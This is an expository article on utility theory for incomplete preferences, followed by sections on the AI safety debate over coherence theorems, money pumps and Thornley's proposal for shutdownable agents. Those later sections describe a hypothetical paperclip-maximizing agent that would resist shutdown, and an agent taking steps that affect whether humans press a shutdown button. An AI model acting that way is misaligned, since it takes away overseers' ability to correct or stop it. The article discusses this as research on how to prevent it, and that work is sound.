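In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a set of expected utilities can represent a preference over lotteries when the prizes form a compact metric space and the preference satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness. This set fully determines the preference, whereas Aumann had obtained a single expected utility that respects it.

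Aumann's cocoa drinker can be represented, for example, by two utility functions that both give coffee 0 and tea 1, with one giving cocoa 0.3 and the other 0.7. The drinker then finds cocoa at least as good as a lottery between tea and coffee if the chance of tea is at most 30 per cent, and the lottery at least as good as cocoa if that chance is at least 70 per cent. Between those figures the two functions rank the options differently, and the drinker has no preference.

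Later theorems relax other assumptions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* extends the approach to general spaces with a mixing operation, where a standard continuity axiom is sufficient only when the dimension is countable. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, dropped transitivity as well by using a collection of sets of functions. Roughly, x ≿ y when every function in at least one of the sets gives x at least as high a value as y. Majority rule among three criteria, which can be intransitive, has this form, with one set for each pair of criteria.

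Continuous multi-utilities were already implicit in Levin's work. Minguzzi notes that whenever x is not at least as good as y, Levin's proof gives a continuous utility with u(x) < u(y), so the continuous utilities together recover the preorder. Bosi and Zuanon explain that continuous functions can represent only closed preorders in this way. They add that the spaces on which every closed preorder has a continuous multi-utility have not yet been fully described.

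When Minguzzi applied Peleg's theorem to relativity, spaciousness became future reflectivity, which means that if p is a limit of events from which one can reach q, then q is a limit of events that one can reach from p. In the barrier example, this fails for p = z and q = y. Minguzzi also applied Levin's theorem, which requires a closed relation, so he used the smallest closed and transitive relation that contains all journeys at up to the speed of light. A spacetime has a continuous time function that increases along all these journeys exactly when no two different events each precede the other in that relation. In that case the time functions form a multi-utility, which means that one event precedes another exactly when every time function has an earlier value at the first event. Levin's theorem also yields the weaker time functions that Minguzzi had derived from Peleg's, under a weaker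 assumption than reflectivity.

The functions in a multi-utility need not be Richter–Peleg utilities. The agent prefers the job (1, 1) to (1, 0), but the first coordinate gives both the value 1. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) showed in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* that a preorder has a multi-utility made up entirely of Richter–Peleg utilities exactly when it has at least one Richter–Peleg utility f. Such a set can be built from any multi-utility by replacing each function v with all the functions v + αf, where α is a positive rational number. If v gives two alternatives the same value but the agent strictly prefers one, adding αf gives the preferred one a higher value. If two of the original functions rank a pair of alternatives in opposite ways, they still do after αf is added, provided α is small enough.

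In the job example, f can be x₁ + x₂, so the new functions are x₁ + α(x₁ + x₂) and x₂ + α(x₁ + x₂). The agent does not rank the present job, (0, 0), against a new job, (−1, 20), which has slightly less pay and much more free time. With α = 1/10, however, both functions are higher for the new job, by 0.9 and 21.9. With α = 1/100, the first function is 0.81 lower for the new job, reflecting the loss of pay. No finite list of values for α is enough, because a large enough gain in free time outweighs the loss of pay even at the smallest α in the list.

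More generally, Alcantud and colleagues proved that a preorder on a connected space is complete if it contains at least one strict preference and is represented by finitely many continuous Richter–Peleg utilities. The theorem does not apply to the coordinates of the plane, which are not Richter–Peleg utilities because each gives equal values to some pairs in which one point is strictly preferred to the other.

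The proof uses the fact that x ≻ y exactly when every function gives x a strictly higher value than y. The set of options worse than x is therefore an intersection of finitely many open sets, so it is open, and the same holds for the set of options better than x. By continuity, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options at most as good as x are both closed. David Schmeidler had proved in 1971 that a preorder with these properties on a connected space is complete if it has any strict preference.

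Schmeidler's theorem has a short proof. Suppose x ≻ y. The options that are better than y or worse than x form an open set. This set is also closed, because it equals the set of options that are at least as good as y or at most as good as x. Since the space is connected, the set contains every option. Now suppose a and b are incomparable. By the previous step, a is better or worse than something, say a ≻ y. Every option is then better than y or worse than a, so b ≻ y. The options worse than both a and b form an open set that contains y. This set is also closed, because an option at most as good as both cannot tie with either without making a and b comparable. It must therefore be the whole space, which is a contradiction because it does not contain a. If a is worse than something, the same argument works with the preference reversed.

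### What the functions reveal about choice

A maximizer of a Richter–Peleg utility is always a maximal option, but a maximizer of another function in a multi-utility may not be. The cocoa drinker strictly prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of tea, because one function assigns cocoa 0.7. The other function assigns 0.3 to both cocoa and the lottery, so someone who maximized it alone could choose the lottery.

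Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, avoids this by giving up closed preferences. The paper characterizes preferences over lotteries for which a compact set of expected utilities respects every strict preference and every indifference. The cocoa drinker would then strictly prefer one option to another only if both functions ranked it strictly higher, so cocoa and the 30 per cent lottery would be incomparable. When a menu contains every mixture of its members, a lottery is maximal exactly when it maximizes the expectation of some function in a suitable convex set. Evren compares an agent with such preferences to one person with several possible selves, and the agent of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition whose members must agree, which is similar to later proposals for committees of subagents.

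In 1980, D. J. White had found a similar link for preorders in general. If a preorder has a Richter–Peleg utility, then every maximal option maximizes at least one such utility. Gorno and Monteiro strengthened this by showing that, for every menu, there is a Richter–Peleg utility whose maximizers on that menu are exactly its maximal options.

It can be constructed from a Richter–Peleg utility v with values between 0 and 1. Every maximal option of the menu, and anything exactly as good as one, gets the value 1. An option x keeps the value v(x) if something in the menu is strictly better than x, and every remaining option x gets 1 + v(x). Within the menu, the maximal options then have the value 1 and all others have less. The new function still preserves every strict preference, because anything strictly better than a maximal option of the menu gets a value above 1.

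This utility may have to change with the menu. In the funding example, $955 and $1,080 are both maximal when they are the only sums on offer, so a utility maximized by exactly the maximal options must give them equal values. The same is true of $950 and $1,080. A single utility for both menus would then give $950 and $955 the same value, although the person prefers $955. Maximizing one fixed function therefore cannot describe an agent who is willing to choose any maximal option.

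For a single option x, however, one function is enough. Gorno and Monteiro assign the value 1 to x and its exact equals, add 1 to v for everything strictly better than x, and leave v unchanged elsewhere. Then x maximizes this function on every menu in which x is maximal.

Both of their results require transitivity. Suppose a record contains a ≻ b and b ∼ c but no comparison between a and c. Both a and c are maximal in the menu {a, c}, but every Richter–Peleg utility has u(a) > u(b) = u(c), so c never maximizes utility on this menu.

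## The debate over whether AI agents need complete preferences, 2019 to 2026

Many writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable AI agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because any other agent would throw away things it values. Incomplete preferences are the main test of this argument, and the people who worked through it did not use Peleg's theorem. Commenters on Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quoted Aumann and also Dubra and colleagues. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) cites neither Peleg nor Richter. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) defines a Richter–Peleg utility on a finite set, though he wrote that he knew of no standard term for it. Most examples in the debate have only a few options, so continuity is irrelevant to them. The dispute is about whether an agent that has a Richter–Peleg utility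 must also act on one.

### Weak utility and committees

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, imagines an agent choosing pizza. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and pepperoni with mushroom to either alone. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Wentworth's "weak utility" is an option's position in a bottom-up list, as in the funding example. One such utility gives cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, and another swaps the values of pepperoni and mushroom.

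Wentworth thinks this misdescribes the agent. A weak utility represents the missing preference as a hidden one that an observer has yet to discover, whereas this agent keeps what it has. He prefers to model it as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so the four pizzas have the utility pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade only if neither number falls. This is a multi-utility representation plus a rule for acting. The order dimension of a preference is the smallest number of members that can represent it this way. It is 2 here and is always finite when there are finitely many options.

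Committees can also model systems whose preferences depend on their history. For example, prices in a financial market may return to earlier levels after wealth has shifted among the traders, and the market may then hold different assets than it did before. The market has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, because the traders will never agree to a change that only redistributes it.

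### Does the agent act on one of its utilities?

Some critics think that incompleteness makes no difference to behaviour. They argue that an agent that must choose between A and B will choose something, and that if it never loses by its choices, it must be acting on one of its one-way utilities. Commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* similarly argued that decision theory is about external behaviour, and that an agent that settles its missing preferences by some consistent rule looks from outside like a utility maximizer.

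The funding example, where A is $950, A+ is $955 and B is the unranked $1,080, tests both claims. Suppose the agent takes A from the menu {A, B} on one occasion and B from {A+, B} on another. If it were maximizing the same Richter–Peleg utility u both times, then u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(A+), so u(A) ≥ u(A+). But A+ ≻ A requires u(A+) > u(A). Each choice alone does maximize such a utility, with B ranked lowest for the first choice and highest for the second.

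The claim about tie-breaking is therefore true only of some rules. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed ranking of finitely many options, consistent with its strict preferences, maximizes a one-way utility, but an agent that tosses a coin at each new choice may not. One commenter conjectured that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it to the end. Thornley found this plausible, but no single utility describes such an agent across games.

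Whether the two choices cost the agent anything depends on whether their results add up. If they are separate problems, neither choice is worse than the alternative on its menu. If the agent keeps both results, however, it has A and B when it could have had B and A+. Petersen analyses a similar case, assuming that order doesn't matter and that improving one part of a pair improves the pair. An agent that plans ahead would rule out A with B, which leaves three plans:

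| Choice from {A, B} | Choice from {A+, B} | Utility that fits both choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | B at the bottom |
| B | A+ | B in the middle |
| B | B | B at the top |

In this example, each undominated plan fits a single utility function, as the critics claim. This doesn't show that the agent has that utility function, because it could adopt a different plan the next time it faced the same menus.

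An agent that follows one Richter–Peleg utility need not maximize expected utility, because only the order of the values matters. The values 1, 2 and 3 for A, A+ and B represent the same order as 1, 2 and 10. An even lottery between A and B averages 2 with the first set, the same as A+ for certain, but 5.5 with the second, which is more than A+. Applying Peleg's theorem to a space of lotteries doesn't guarantee an expected utility either, because the continuous function it provides need not be a probability-weighted average. Aumann, and later Dubra and colleagues, obtained expected utilities by also assuming independence.

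### Trades that leave an agent worse off

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Suppose the agent has the $955 allocation and can swap it for the $1,080 allocation. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. It can then swap the $1,080 allocation for the $950 one, and may accept again. It now has the $950 allocation when it could have kept the $955 one, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

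Wentworth's committee avoids this by refusing the first trade. But if it starts with $950 and can trade first for $1,080 and then for $955, it again refuses the first trade and so misses an allocation that it strictly prefers. Thornley pointed out this weakness in the veto rule.

Thornley mainly disputed the claim that theorems prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. He examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them implies it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about which preferences have an expected-utility representation and does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it assumes complete preferences. Some critics thought that Thornley's title overstated the point and that completeness was a reasonable assumption. One asked for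 a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks complete preferences.

Thornley also proposed a rule that blocks the pump. The agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it turned down earlier, so after giving up $955, it refuses $950 and keeps $1,080. This doesn't conflict with its preferences, since it never preferred $950 to $1,080.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. A foresighted agent does this only if at least one of them is not worse than X. To force the agent to act against a preference, the rule would have to exclude, say, Y for being worse than X and leave only Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, contradicting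 the requirement that at least one option is not worse than X.

As first stated, the rule was too strict under uncertainty. An agent may turn down X for a gamble, lose, and then get the chance to swap its poor result for something slightly worse than X. The rule would make it refuse, which would be foolish, and Thornley agreed to apply the rule only when no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. The rule also doesn't settle the second series of trades, because an agent that keeps $950 at the first step has not yet turned down anything better.

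The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended money-pump arguments with the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this principle. Thornley replies that predicting AI behaviour depends on whether capable agents will follow such a rule, not on whether philosophers would call it rational. This seems right, although the agent must remember its past choices, and each one restricts it further. Once it has taken A over B, it must refuse to trade A for anything worse than B. Thornley conceded that a wide enough variety of past choices would force the agent to act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen.

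In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell gave another reason to expect complete preferences: an agent or its designer can gain by completing them. In the job example, suppose one committee member cares only about pay and the other only about free time, and two offers are equally likely. One adds 3 units of pay and removes 1 unit of free time, and the other adds 3 units of free time and removes 1 unit of pay. Under the veto rule, the committee refuses both. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit. The committee then behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of pay and free time.

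This is a good argument against the veto rule, but it does not show that preferences must be complete. Accepting only the first offer changes expected pay by +1.5 and expected free time by −0.5, while accepting only the second changes pay by −0.5 and free time by +1.5. Neither plan is worse than accepting both offers, because each is better for one member. The argument therefore rules out only one of the four plans, and the agent may have no preference among the other three.

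### Petersen's theorems and the dispute over trammelling

Petersen argued that Wentworth and Lorell had in effect assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and gives up its default option only for something it strictly prefers. His alternative, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent first rejects every plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, and any plan exactly as good as a rejected one. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. If it starts with $950 and can trade for $1,080 and then for $955, it rejects the plan to keep $950 and may end with either $1,080 or $955.

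Petersen proved that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The theorems assume strong acyclicity, finitely many plans and, under uncertainty, precise probabilities. Without uncertainty, the result holds both for an agent that makes a new plan at every step and for one that reasons backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, it still holds for the agent that reasons backwards, but for the one that replans, it also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Incomplete preferences therefore do not by themselves lead to dominated strategies.

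When the options are countable, these agents therefore have a Richter–Peleg utility, but they don't have to maximize one. For example, the rule permits them to choose A from {A, B} and B from {A+, B} in separate decision problems.

Petersen then asked whether repeated choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences, a process he called trammelling. This can happen when the agent discovers options it had not foreseen. Suppose it gives up $955 for $1,080, expects no more offers, and is then offered $950. It must now refuse, although it has no preference between $950 and $1,080. This kind of trammelling does not occur if no new options appear.

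When new options do appear, Petersen's bound depends on comparability classes, which are groups in which every option is comparable to every other and to nothing outside the group. If preference and comparability are both transitive and no chance events intervene, the agent's choice stays open between at least as many options as there are classes. In the funding example, the classes are {$950, $955} and {$1,080}, so the choice between $955 and $1,080 always stays open. Requiring comparability to be transitive excludes many ordinary preferences. In the job example, (0, 0) is comparable to both (3, 1) and (1, 3), but those two are not comparable to each other.

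Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent does all its trammelling at the start. It picks one of the permissible plans and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen compared the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the application. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to leave its off switch alone cares what the agent does after picking a plan.

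Another commenter applied the trade from A to B to A+ to this problem. In this version, humans have pressed the shutdown button in B but not in A or A+. An agent that avoids dominated plans will not settle for A, so it may take steps that affect whether humans press the button. Petersen replied that the agent may end with either B or A+, so it has no reason to make one more likely than the other. He also agreed that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down.

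### Agents that do not resist shutdown

The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when humans press a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to solve it with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

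Complete preferences cannot have this pattern. If the agent were exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any improvement to the long one would make the agent prefer it, and so give it a reason to resist shutdown. With a preferential gap, the agent still lacks a preference after the improvement, and with Thornley's gaps this is true for improvements of any size.

Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. This seems to imply that the agent will sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both lotteries over the same possible run lengths. He also assumes that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change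 their probabilities. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream wheel equally won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent never gives anything up merely to make one run length more likely than another.

His main example is a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips. By resisting shutdown, it would lose one paperclip but be more likely to run for longer.

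| Action | Paperclips if shut down after 1 step | Paperclips if shut down after 2 steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, and so allows it.

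The number of paperclips is a Richter–Peleg utility for this agent, since it prefers the trajectory with more paperclips when two have the same length. The agent is safe only if it doesn't maximize the expected value of that utility. The proof also requires that the agent give something up to resist shutdown, so it doesn't cover an agent that can avoid shutdown without doing so. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent maximizes an expected utility that ignores the probabilities of different lengths. He notes that its preferences are then complete in deployment, because the gaps in its preferences between trajectories don't produce gaps between the lotteries it actually faces.

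To train such agents, Thornley and his coauthors reduce the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly, and prevent the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Suppose there are two lengths and each repetition halves the reward. Over four rounds, always choosing the same length earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875. Tossing a fair coin each time earns about 2.73 on average. The agent cannot alternate deliberately because it has no memory of earlier rounds, so randomizing is its best policy.

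Thornley reports that this method worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues then used it to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds, small environments made up of squares. They measured Neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and Usefulness, assessed relative to length. The agents were close to optimal on both. This shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choice, but a gridworld does not test whether a capable agent would keep that pattern when it could gain by changing it.

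In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the human's shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. Such a preference can be complete, but it violates the Archimedean condition, so representing it requires a ranked list of utilities instead of a single expected utility. The agent must prefer shutting down when told to and running otherwise, which they say is hard to learn from preference data. Thornley's proposal avoids part of this difficulty, because the agent doesn't have to learn what humans count as resisting shutdown.

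### Measuring completeness in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models already have something like a utility function. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger models made more coherent choices. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so no single answer could express incomparability.

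Forced choices cause the same problem with human subjects. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no way to say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people must choose between incomparable options, their choices will look irrational in the data a system learns from, since they may choose at random and later reverse their choice.

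An experimenter can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one option and repeating the trials. Suppose a model picks A over B about half the time, and A+ is a slightly better version of A. If the model is indifferent between A and B, it should pick A+ over B every time. If it still picks A+ over B about half the time, and always picks A+ over A, it has a preferential gap in Thornley's behavioural sense.

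The same data could also come from a model that has a complete ranking at each moment but whose utilities vary randomly from one answer to the next. Suppose the utilities are normally distributed, with those of A and A+ centred on 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that of B centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The model then almost always picks A+ over A, but picks A over B 48 per cent of the time and A+ over B 52 per cent. With a few hundred answers, an experimenter could not reliably tell this from a preferential gap. The average utilities of A, B and A+ (0, 0.5 and 1) are also a Richter–Peleg utility for an agent with the gap, so a fitted utility function is not evidence that the model's preferences are complete.
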